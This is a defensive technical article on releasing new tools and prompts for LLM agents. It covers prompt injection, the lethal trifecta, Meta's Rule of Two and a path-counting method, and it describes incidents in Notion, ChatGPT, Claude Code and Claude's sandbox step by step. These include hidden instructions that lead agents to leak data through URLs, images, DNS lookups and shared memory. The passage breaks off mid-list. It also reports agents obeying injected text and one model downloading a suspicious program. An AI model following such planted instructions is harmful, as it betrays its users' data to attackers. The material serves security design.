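# Canary releases for new tools and prompts in LLM agents

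## Agents, tools, prompts and canary releases

A canary release is a way to introduce a change to software that is already in use. The operator gives the changed version to a small share of users for a limited time, compares it with the unchanged version that everyone else still has, and then extends or withdraws the change. The method also applies to LLM agents, which are language models that choose and call tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that reads a customer record or sends an email.

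A canary release measures how a change behaves in ordinary use, but not what an attacker could make the changed agent do. Attacks are a pressing concern for agents because an attacker may not need access to the system and can sometimes manipulate the agent with just a sentence in an email it reads.

### One session, step by step

In an invented example, a support agent at an online shop has two tools, one that reads a customer's ticket and one that looks up an order. An employee asks the agent to summarise ticket 4127 and draft a reply.

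1. The application, meaning the developer's ordinary code around the model, sends the model a request. The request holds the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer gives the model in every session), the tool descriptions (the text that tells the model what each tool does and when to use it) and the employee's message.
2. The model responds with a tool call: the name of the ticket tool and the argument 4127, in a structured format.
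3. The application runs the function and gets the ticket, in which a customer complains that order 88310 never arrived.
4. The application sends a second request, which repeats everything so far and adds the text of the ticket.
5. The model responds with a call to the order tool, with 88310 as the argument.
6. The application runs that call too and returns the order record, including the customer's address. The model writes the summary and the draft, calls no further tool, and the loop ends.

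Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model here only requests a tool call and does not execute it. The model receives the tool's description and result, but never the code that runs in between. The developer can therefore add a check between steps 2 and 3, where ordinary code can refuse a call before it has any effect. The developer loses this checkpoint when the model's vendor runs the tool. Anthropic executes web searches, web fetches and code on its own servers, and those calls are usually complete before the application receives any trace of them, so a team that adds such a tool cannot rely on its own code to stop a bad call.

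The order number in step 5 came from the ticket, which a stranger wrote. Nothing went wrong there. Agents are useful because what they read shapes what they do next, but an attacker can exploit this.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Tool descriptions are part of the model's prompt, even though they look like configuration. OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that its system inserts them into the system message, where they count as input tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the prompt template, which starts with a sentence about the available tools, followed by the tool definitions and then the developer's own system prompt.

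The rest of the session joins the same text. A chat application stores a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, usually with special tokens marking where each role begins, and the model continues the sequence. A tool result enters the list as a plain string, as an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows. At step 4, the model therefore receives the developer's rules, the employee's request and the stranger's ticket as one sequence of tokens with markers between them.

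Prompt injection is text planted in content an agent reads that gets the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. SQL injection, an old attack on databases, also passes off data as a command, but programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command so that the database engine can never execute the rest. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never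 have a complete remedy of that kind.

Role markers do not reliably supply the missing division, because a model can respond more to a passage's style than to its marker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which role marker surrounded a passage. They used the same training passages under every marker, so the probes could pick up only the marker's own effect. They then applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% when the markers labelled the whole conversation as user text. These figures come from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. The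 measure also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

If models do not reliably track where text came from, they must resist attacks in some other way, and Ye and colleagues argue that they mostly recognise attacks that resemble those in training. An experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), fits that account. The researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. Against attacks that neither copy had met, the copy with more training examples did worse. At its worst, it was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 for the other copy. The researchers attribute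 this partly to the larger collection consisting of thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team had picked tasks already known to be weak, but the pattern held in three of their four set-ups.

Whether prompt injection is still unsolved in practice is more open to dispute than it was a year ago. In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) called it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a similar view in June from Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP. Results from a large public competition support that view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%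 depending on the model.

The best counter-evidence came in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's own figures, which show no successful attack on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios and a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. That is a large improvement, but it applies to one model and a fixed set of tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares it with other models. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best model from another developer and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded only 3.1% of the time, so allowing 15 attempts raised the attacker's chances more than sixfold. Unlike an ordinary software fault, an attacker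 can revise a failed attempt and try again. The post concludes that prevention is impossible in the general case but is getting much better in specific ones. A team planning a release would be wise to assume that some injection will get through.

If an attack gets through, the possible damage depends on the agent's tools. David C equates it with whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and he recommends limits in ordinary code over attempts to filter out malicious text. In the support example, a hostile ticket could distort the draft reply or pull up another customer's order, but the output goes only to the employee, though adding a third tool could change that.

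### What counts as a change

Teams that release conventional software think of a change as new code. An agent can behave differently, or become more dangerous, when nobody has touched the code, so the list of changes that need a release process is longer:

- A new tool. Besides its own function, it competes with the existing tools for the model's choice: OpenAI advises developers to keep the number of initially available functions small for accuracy, with fewer than 20 as a soft limit. It can also complete what the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, which is private data, untrusted content and external communication together in one agent.
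- An edited tool description. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", so a rewording can alter when the agent uses a tool and for what.
- An edited schema, the formal specification of a tool's arguments. Daniel Vaughan's *Tool Schema Safety* (2026) reports a finding by Pan and colleagues that tool specifications in schema format make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The finding concerns the format as a whole, and it does not give the effect of any single edit.
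- An edited system prompt. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* tells developers that they can steer through the prompt whether the model calls a tool or answers directly.
- A wider permission or network setting. Here the model may receive exactly the same text as before. The same order tool, given credentials for every customer's orders instead of one customer's, exposes far more to a successful attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) states the relation plainly: potential damage scales directly with the trust and permissions that a user has granted. A new entry on the egress allowlist, the list of the only network destinations that an agent's environment may contact, belongs here too.
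- A new model. On the Gray Swan test, the three GPT-5.6 variants gave way within 15 attempts at rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. A team that moves from the first to the last to save money, with prompt and tools untouched, more than doubles that rate.

An agent's tools can change without any decision by the team that runs it. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an outside publisher host a tool on its own servers. The publisher can then alter the tool after the team has reviewed it, and no edit will appear in the team's own repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined MCP servers between July and October 2026 and found that 67% ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the deployed code. Ox sells protection against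 such risks, and the figure may describe suspect servers better than servers in general.

### Canary releases and canary tokens

Canary releases are named after the canaries used in coal mines. In 1913 the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking a caged canary into a mine to detect dangerous gases, which overcome the small, fast-breathing bird before they overcome people. In software, Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. For an agent, the control is a group of users or sessions that stay on the old version. Comparing the two helps engineers decide whether to proceed or roll back.

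Google's worked example is a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If the operator deploys that version everywhere, one request in five fails. If the operator sends it 5% of the traffic and the old version is close to faultless, the overall error rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1%.

While the canary runs, the defect raises the service's overall error rate by one percentage point instead of twenty. This also makes the defect hard to see, because an overall rate of 1% may look like everyday noise. Google therefore recommends that operators measure each version separately. The error rate is then 20% in the canary and almost zero in the control.

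*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automates this comparison inside Google for hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The system covers configuration and data as well as program code, which is good precedent for canarying prompt edits. It runs checks, such as whether the canary's crash rate is significantly greater than the control's, and returns a pass or a fail. It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, and Davidovič and Beyer stress that it does not try to establish absolute health. A weakness that the old and new versions share will therefore pass.

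The more serious limit for agents is that a small canary may not contain data theft. The 5% canary protects the service from failed requests because their harm grows in proportion to the traffic exposed. But one hijacked session among the 5% may be enough to copy every record the agent's credentials can reach, and each tool call in it may return a success code. According to a footnote in Google's chapter, the analysis does not cover the impact of incidents such as a data leak.

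A canary token is a planted fake secret, such as a password that does not work or a customer who does not exist, whose appearance outside the system shows that data has leaked. Unlike a canary release, it involves no partial deployment or control group. A team can plant tokens in the records that an agent reads during a canary release, and then "the canary fired" could mean that the error rate rose or that somebody stole data. These call for different responses, so release plans and alerts should use the full terms.

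### Two questions for every release

Developers releasing a change first need to know whether it makes the agent perform worse in ordinary use. A canary release is well suited to testing this because real users send requests that no test author thought of, and the control group shows what would have happened without the change.

The team also needs to know how the change affects the agent's exploitable capability set, which is everything an attacker who controls some of the content the agent reads could make it do. A week of canary traffic may contain no attacks, in which case a clean result provides no information about this set. Suppose the shop gives its support agent a tool for sending email. In the canary group, the replies could go out correctly, employees could save time, and errors could stay level with the control, even if a single hostile ticket could make the agent mail customers'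 addresses to a stranger. To find that out, the team has to trace what the tools permit in combination and then attack the agent.

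## How one added tool changes what an attacker can do

The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends on which tools the agent has in combination, so companies miss much of the risk when they approve tools one at a time, as they often do with software components. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on MCP, lists pairs of ordinary tools that leak data when an attacker chains them, such as a database query followed by an email sender. Each tool may comply fully with the company's security policy.

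*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering. In its example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. The agent has permission for every step, so a check that looks at one call at a time approves them all.

Combining tools gives an agent no new elementary ability, as *Runaway Reaction* (2026) points out, but it enlarges the set of things the agent can do with the abilities it has. Every part of a safe combination must be safe, because the combination can do whatever each part can do alone. But safe parts can form an unsafe combination, as *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small example. In the example, capability *c* is forbidden and can be reached only by combining capabilities *a* and *b*. An agent with only *a* is safe, and so is an agent with only *b*, but together they can reach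 *c*. A reviewer will miss this problem when working from a diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to one other, because such a diagram cannot show that *c* requires both *a* and *b*.

The proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for it in ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed when the researchers checked them individually. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because their combined abilities matched one of ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files plus sending data over the network. After human review of a sample of 200 flagged matches, the researchers estimated that only 18.2% were real risks. Under a further assumption,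 they project that about 4% of all pairs are dangerous, or roughly 8,600 pairs that a scan of single skills would miss.

### The lethal trifecta

Data theft needs a particular combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes it as three properties of one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered
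- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker

Untrusted content brings in the attacker's instructions, private data is what the attacker wants, and external communication sends it to the attacker. An agent with only two of these properties can still misbehave, but an attacker has no complete route for stealing data through it.

A single tool can supply more than one property. An email reader gives the agent access to private messages and exposes it to untrusted content, because anyone can write to the inbox. Willison's extreme example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker had filed, read private code repositories, and publish what it found there in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

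Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. A team that assembles its own agent from other people's tools has no vendor to fix such leaks for it.

An attacker's text can look like ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up on a company restructuring, but it contains instructions for the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI analyses such cases using terms from conventional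 security, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). A new tool can supply the source or the sink.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned the trifecta into a design rule and widened it. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

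- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or issuing a refund. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells the bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The bot reads the spam (A), has access to the inbox (B) and can send new mail (C), so the attack can run from start to finish. Removing any one property breaks the chain:

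1. Without A, the bot processes mail only from trusted senders such as close friends, and the spam never reaches the model.
2. Without B, the bot has no sensitive data or systems within reach, for example because it runs in a test environment. The attacker can hijack it but gains nothing of value.
3. Without C, the bot sends mail only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

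Each remedy has a drawback. A bot that ignores strangers has limited use in an ordinary inbox, and one commentator on Meta's post considered telling spam from trusted mail the big problem. A trusted friend can also forward a stranger's text. A bot without sensitive data cannot manage a real inbox. The third remedy keeps most of the bot's usefulness, but it takes someone's time and depends on that person reading the drafts.

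The rule also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and then loses its ability to communicate when it starts using internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because instructions from a hostile web page stay in the agent's context after browsing ends. If the agent regained outbound access after reading internal records, those instructions could still cause it to send the records out.

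### Harm without private data

Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. But Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that are not sensitive, such as a sandbox cut off from production. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

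Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but the result then depends heavily on how a team reads the word "sensitive". Suppose a shop runs an agent that reads public product reviews and hides the abusive ones. The agent sees no private data, so a team that takes B to mean private data will count two properties and approve it. A competitor could then post a review containing an instruction to hide every five-star rating. On Ayzenberg's reading, the live review page is itself a sensitive system, so the tool that hides reviews brings both B and C, and the agent needs supervision.

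In a more serious example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. This can do damage even if no data leaves the company, because the attacker's code could end up in the product. A review that looks only for data theft will miss such rogue actions. Willison reports that Google treats rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as separate risks.

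Meta says that its rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a response. Designs that follow the rule can still fail if, for example, a user confirms a warning without reading it. Misinformation can matter even when the agent cannot send anything, because an employee who believes a false ticket summary may send a customer's details to the wrong person.

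### Counting the paths for data theft

The Rule of Two tells a team whether an agent has a dangerous combination, but not how many routes there are to check. For data theft, a simple count gives that number. The team labels each tool with one or more letters:

- U, an untrusted source, returns content that an attacker could have written or altered.
- P, a private source, returns data that outsiders should not see.
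- O, an outbound channel, can carry data out of the system.

A data-theft path runs from an untrusted source through a private source to an outbound channel. Any U can combine with any P and any O, so if the letters also stand for the number of tools with each label,

paths to review = U × P × O.

Suppose the shop's support agent now only summarises tickets, which it shows to staff as plain text. It has four tools:

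| Tool | What it returns | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | A customer's support ticket | U, P |
| `read_reviews` | Public product reviews | U |
| `look_up_order` | An order record | P |
| `read_staff_notes` | Employees' notes about a customer | P |

The ticket tool has two labels because a customer writes the ticket and often puts private details in it. The order tool has only a P, which assumes that it returns only fields the shop's systems generate or validate. If the shop later let customers add a free-text delivery note to their orders, the tool would need a U as well. With two untrusted sources, three private sources and no outbound channel, the agent has 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 paths.

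A developer now adds `fetch_url` so that the agent can open links that customers paste into their tickets. The tool needs a U because anyone can publish a web page. It also needs an O, even though it seems only to read, because requesting a web address sends that address to whoever runs the server. The agent now has 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 paths.

One of the nine runs from `read_ticket` through `read_staff_notes` to `fetch_url`:

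1. An attacker opens a ticket about a late parcel. The ticket says that, to trace the parcel, the agent must read the notes on a certain customer and open a tracking page with those notes at the end of its address.
2. An employee asks for a summary, and the agent reads the ticket.
3. The agent calls `read_staff_notes` for the customer that the ticket names.
4. The agent calls `fetch_url` with the notes inside the address. The attacker's server returns an ordinary-looking page and keeps the address in its log.
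5. The agent writes a normal summary, and the employee sees nothing wrong.

Three of the nine paths begin with `fetch_url`. In those, the ticket itself may contain nothing malicious, and the attacker's instructions are on the page it links to.

The value of a private source to an attacker changes as well. If the shop gives the agent a fourth private source, such as payment records, the number of paths depends on what the agent already has:

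| Agent | U | P | O | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four tools | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Original tools and payment records | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Original tools and `fetch_url` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Original tools, `fetch_url` and payment records | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Original tools, `fetch_url` and an email sender | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The payment tool adds no paths if it is added before `fetch_url` and three if it is added after. In general, a tool labelled only P adds U × O paths, and a tool labelled only O adds U × P. A team therefore has to repeat the count for each agent and each addition, rather than approve the payment tool once for every agent.

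A tool with all three labels adds the most paths. If the shop connected an email account that the agent could read and send from, instead of a tool that only sends email, that one addition would take the original agent from zero paths to 3 × 4 × 1 = 12.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, sorted real tools into nearly the same classes. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers and confirmed that 1,062 could perform at least one step of a data theft: 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only 19 tools could perform more than one step, and only two could perform all three. A reviewer looking for tools that could steal data alone would have found those two and approved the rest. The formula gives about 37.6 million paths for the whole collection. Nobody would install all of these tools in one agent, but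 the figure shows how many paths a reviewer could miss by checking each tool separately.

### What the count leaves out

An agent with 18 paths has twice as many combinations to check as one with nine, but it is not twice as likely to lose data. The likelihood of an attack succeeding along any path depends on other things.

One factor is how naturally the tools fit together. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three popular tools and attacked each chain ten times in Cursor, a coding application set to run tools automatically. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and the most vulnerable leaked eight times. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers attribute its resistance to those tools having little to do with each other.

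Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. In tests of one chain with several wordings and applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while attacks on DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in most trials, although the number of paths was the same for all four. Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they directly asked models, without any injection, to download and run a suspicious program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started the download in all 39 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Their explanation is that the installed skills determine what an agent can reach, and the model determines whether it goes there.

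The formula also ignores permissions and the order of calls. Restricting `look_up_order` to the customer whose ticket is open would limit the damage, but the number of paths would stay at nine. The agent has to receive the attacker's instructions and the private data before it makes the outbound call, so a one-way switch like Meta's removes paths that the formula still counts.

Finally, the result depends on how accurate the labels are. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to read tool descriptions, with people checking its answers. It marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, more than five times as many as the researchers could confirm by running them. Some of the difference may be due to tools that they could not set up properly. Poor labels can also let attacks through. Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that relies on a written record of what each tool may do with data. It blocked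 every attack when experts had written the records, but only 27.3% with naive ones.

A wrong label does the most damage when it leads a team to count zero paths. A team that overlooks the agent's only outbound channel concludes that there are no paths and checks nothing, whereas overcounting only adds a few harmless paths to check.

### Outbound channels that are easy to miss

Most teams will recognise an email sender as an outbound channel, and many will require a person to approve each message. OpenAI's guide for enterprises discusses an agent much like the shop's, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and warns that such approval does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path. Several of those other paths do not look like sending:

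- Web addresses. Any tool that requests a web address can leak data as `fetch_url` does. A list of trusted websites helps less than it seems to, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a request that starts on a trusted site can finish on the attacker's.

- Search queries. A search tool sends its query to whoever runs the search. If that is a large search engine, the attacker may never see the query, but a search box on the attacker's own site delivers it directly. OpenAI applies the same check to searches in its Deep Research product as to page visits. The next section describes a leak through web search in Notion 3.0.

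- Rendered images. An agent can leak data through an image without calling any tool. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, describes how an injected instruction could make ChatGPT write a reference to an image on any server, with private data in the image's address. The chat window then requested the image in order to display it, and the data went along. The security blog Embrace The Red, in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, recounts that its author reported the leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft, which had the same problem in Bing Chat, fixed it that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI's first countermeasures came in December.

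- Link previews. Chat applications such as Slack and Telegram can show a preview of a linked page, and to do so they request the page as soon as the message appears. The security company PromptArmor warns that an agent's reply can therefore leak data before anybody clicks. An application that posts to Slack can turn previews off for its messages, as Willison (2024) notes. If the shop delivered its ticket summaries as Slack messages with previews on, the original agent would go from zero paths to 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 without a new tool. The words "plain text" in the example therefore have to describe what the employee's screen does with the summary, as well as what the model writes.

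- DNS lookups. Before a computer contacts a named server, it asks the domain name system (DNS) for the server's numerical address. That request can reach a name server under the control of the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can read whatever an agent has placed in front of it as a subdomain. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes such an attack on Anthropic's coding agent. Text in a file got the agent to find a secret key and put it into the server name for `ping`, a command that tests connections. Claude Code normally asked for approval before it ran a command, but `ping` and three other network commands were exempt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025. Blocking web requests alone would not have stopped it, because the data leaves with the lookup.

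- Writes to shared documents and records. An agent can leak data without contacting any new server if it writes to a place that the attacker can read. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, recounts a demonstration by General Analysis with a support-ticket database. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest tickets. One of them tells the agent to read a table of private access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the same route. In the chains that Zhao and colleagues tested, edits to Notion pages carried data out in seven of ten runs, and new documents in the office application Feishu did so in six. For the ticket agent, a tool that adds comments needs an O if customers can see the comments.

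- Arguments to a remotely hosted tool. When a tool runs on another company's server, that company receives every argument the agent passes to it. A translation tool needs the text that it translates, so an injected instruction can hide customer records in an ordinary translation request. The publisher also controls what comes back, so such a tool deserves both U and O. Adding one to the original ticket agent creates nine paths, as `fetch_url` does. Whether the data reaches an attacker depends on the publisher's honesty and security, which the shop may have no means of checking.

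### How memory can join two safe sessions

Meta applies its rule within a session and treats a new session as a clean start, with a fresh context window (the text that the model receives). But many agents also keep a memory, which holds notes from one session that the application loads into later ones, so the new context is no longer fresh.

Suppose the shop splits its agent's work into two sessions to avoid the trifecta. The research session can open web pages but can't access customer data, so it has 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 paths. The records session has three private sources and an email sender but reads no outside content, so it has 0 × 3 × 1 = 0 paths. The shop then gives both sessions the same memory to save time.

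1. The research session opens a web page that contains an attacker's text, phrased as a company policy. According to this text, staff must copy all customer notes to an audit address.
2. The agent saves the policy to memory as something worth keeping.
3. The next day, an employee starts a records session. The application loads the saved notes, including the false policy.
4. The agent reads the customer notes and emails them to the attacker.

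The theft can also run in the opposite direction. The agent saves a customer's details during the records session, and a hostile page in a later research session gets the agent to put those details into a web address.

To make the count reflect this, the shop should treat memory as a tool and label it both U and P in each session that can read it. The research session then has 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 paths, and the records session has 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. The commentator on Meta's post asked whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own internal state. He guessed that it did not, but thought the question would become crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. The example supports this, because the research session contributes to the damage by writing to the agent's own memory.

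OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that a poisoned memory can also affect other users. If all employees' sessions share one memory, a hostile ticket that one employee opens can influence the agent's work for everyone. Teams of agents create more connections between sessions, and *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) predicts severe security risks as sub-agents combine tools across several sessions.

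Any storage that one process writes and another reads can be used the same way, even if nobody calls it memory. Willison describes an attack on Cline, the maker of a coding agent, in which the nightly release process loaded something an attacker had planted. The attacker stole the secrets that process held for publishing Cline's software. Cline had received a report of the flaw but did not act on it promptly. An anonymous attacker then published a version of the package that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

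## Two product releases that opened a route for data theft

In September 2025, Notion and Anthropic each added an agent feature to an existing product, and outside researchers soon showed that attackers could use each feature to steal private data. The data could leave through Notion's web search tool and, in Claude, through Anthropic's own API, both of which look harmless.

### A search tool that accepted web addresses

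Notion is an application where companies keep documents, notes and databases. On 18 September 2025, Notion released version 3.0 with an agent that could do anything a user could, including jobs that ran for more than 20 minutes and changed hundreds of pages (Notion, 2025). The agent could draw on the workspace, connected services such as Slack and GitHub, and the web.

A day later Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, relayed a demonstration by Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity. It worked as follows:

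1. The attacker prepares a PDF that looks like a customer feedback report and hides instructions in it as white text on a white background.
2. A user uploads the PDF and asks the agent for a summary.
3. The agent follows the hidden instructions, reads the company's client list, and joins the clients' names and revenue into one string.
4. The agent adds the string to a web address on the attacker's server and passes that address to the search tool as a query.
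5. The attacker's server records the address, and with it the client data.

This is the same as the `fetch_url` path in the shop example, except that the outbound channel is called a search tool. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, then a leading model.

The new capability is harder to identify. In May, Notion (2025) had already released a Research mode that read the workspace, connected tools and the web to draft documents. The product therefore combined private data, untrusted content and some kind of web access four months before version 3.0, which added an agent that carried out long chains of actions by itself. Raghuram's attack on version 3.0 sent data out through the search tool, which accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. His result does not show whether Research mode had the same weakness. Either way, a reviewer who examined only the newly announced agent could easily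 have overlooked the search tool.

Notion responded within four days of the release. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that the company improved its detection of injected instructions, including those hidden in attachments. Notion also required users to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them, and let administrators turn off the agents' web access.

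These measures differ in strength. Detection can miss an attack, as Notion warns its customers. Turning off web access closes the channel whatever the model does. Ordinary code can enforce the pause for link approval, but a person still has to make the right decision. Under the current rule in Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an agent must ask before it uses an address that was not in the user's prompt. That would have interrupted Raghuram's attack, because the address came from the PDF and the client list. The user would then have had to notice the client data in a long link, and Anthropic's figures in the next section suggest that people approve most such requests. Willison had proposed a simpler short-term fix of stopping the search tool from accepting addresses at all.

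### An image that loaded before the user could refuse

A second leak in Notion bypassed link approval because the data left before the user could answer. PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published on 7 January 2026, describes a user who uploads a job applicant's CV containing hidden instructions and asks Notion AI to update a hiring tracker.

1. The agent collects the text of the tracker and adds it to an address on the attacker's server.
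2. The agent inserts an image into the tracker, with that address as the image's source.
3. Notion saves the edit, and the user's browser requests the image. The request delivers the text to the attacker.
4. Notion asks the user whether to trust the external site.

By step 4, the answer to the approval prompt makes no difference, because Notion has already saved the edit and saving it caused the browser to contact the attacker. The approval had to come before the save to be of any use, but someone watching the screen would have seen a prompt that seemed to work. The stolen data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and diversity hiring goals. Images were already a known way to send data out, since ChatGPT had leaked data in the same way in 2023.

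PromptArmor was studying how data could leave Notion, so it did not try to get past Notion's scanner for uploaded files. It argued that an attacker could instead put the instructions in a web page or a Notion page, which the scanner did not appear to check. The demonstration therefore shows that data could get out, but not how often the scanner would have caught a CV containing malicious instructions. PromptArmor also found that Notion Mail's drafting assistant loaded images in drafts, although that assistant seemed to have access only to material the user had mentioned.

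The firm had reported the flaw on 24 December through HackerOne, a service that receives such reports on behalf of companies. HackerOne's staff closed the report five days later as not applicable, before Notion's team had seen it. Notion contacted PromptArmor on the day of publication and deployed a fix for document edits that night. The flaw stayed open for two weeks after the first report, mostly because the report had not reached anyone who could act on it.

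### Network access for Claude's code environment

From the first day, Anthropic let Claude's new file-creation feature connect to only a short list of network destinations. *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) announced on 9 September that Claude could produce spreadsheets, documents and slides. Claude does this by writing code and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Willison's *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* (2025) explains that an older tool had run JavaScript in the user's own browser. The new sandbox ran on a server, where Claude could execute shell commands and install software packages from the internet.

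Installing packages requires a network connection, so Anthropic gave the sandbox an egress allowlist, a list of domains it could contact. The list contained GitHub, the main package registries for Python and JavaScript, and two Anthropic domains. Willison asked Claude to contact several other websites, and each attempt failed. One of the two Anthropic domains was `api.anthropic.com`, the address that developers' programs use to reach Claude.

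Anthropic warned at launch that the feature could put data at risk and told users to monitor their chats closely. Its help article said in general terms that hidden instructions could get Claude to read a connected source and leak the contents through a network request from the sandbox. Willison thought the advice to monitor chats unfairly passed the problem to users. His best guess was that Anthropic still gave the warning, despite the restrictions, because of GitHub.

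In October, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a route for data theft through Anthropic's own domain. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains how he used the Files API, which lets developers upload files to their Anthropic accounts. Each upload includes an API key, a secret code that determines which account receives the file.

1. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key.
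2. Claude retrieves the user's latest conversation and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
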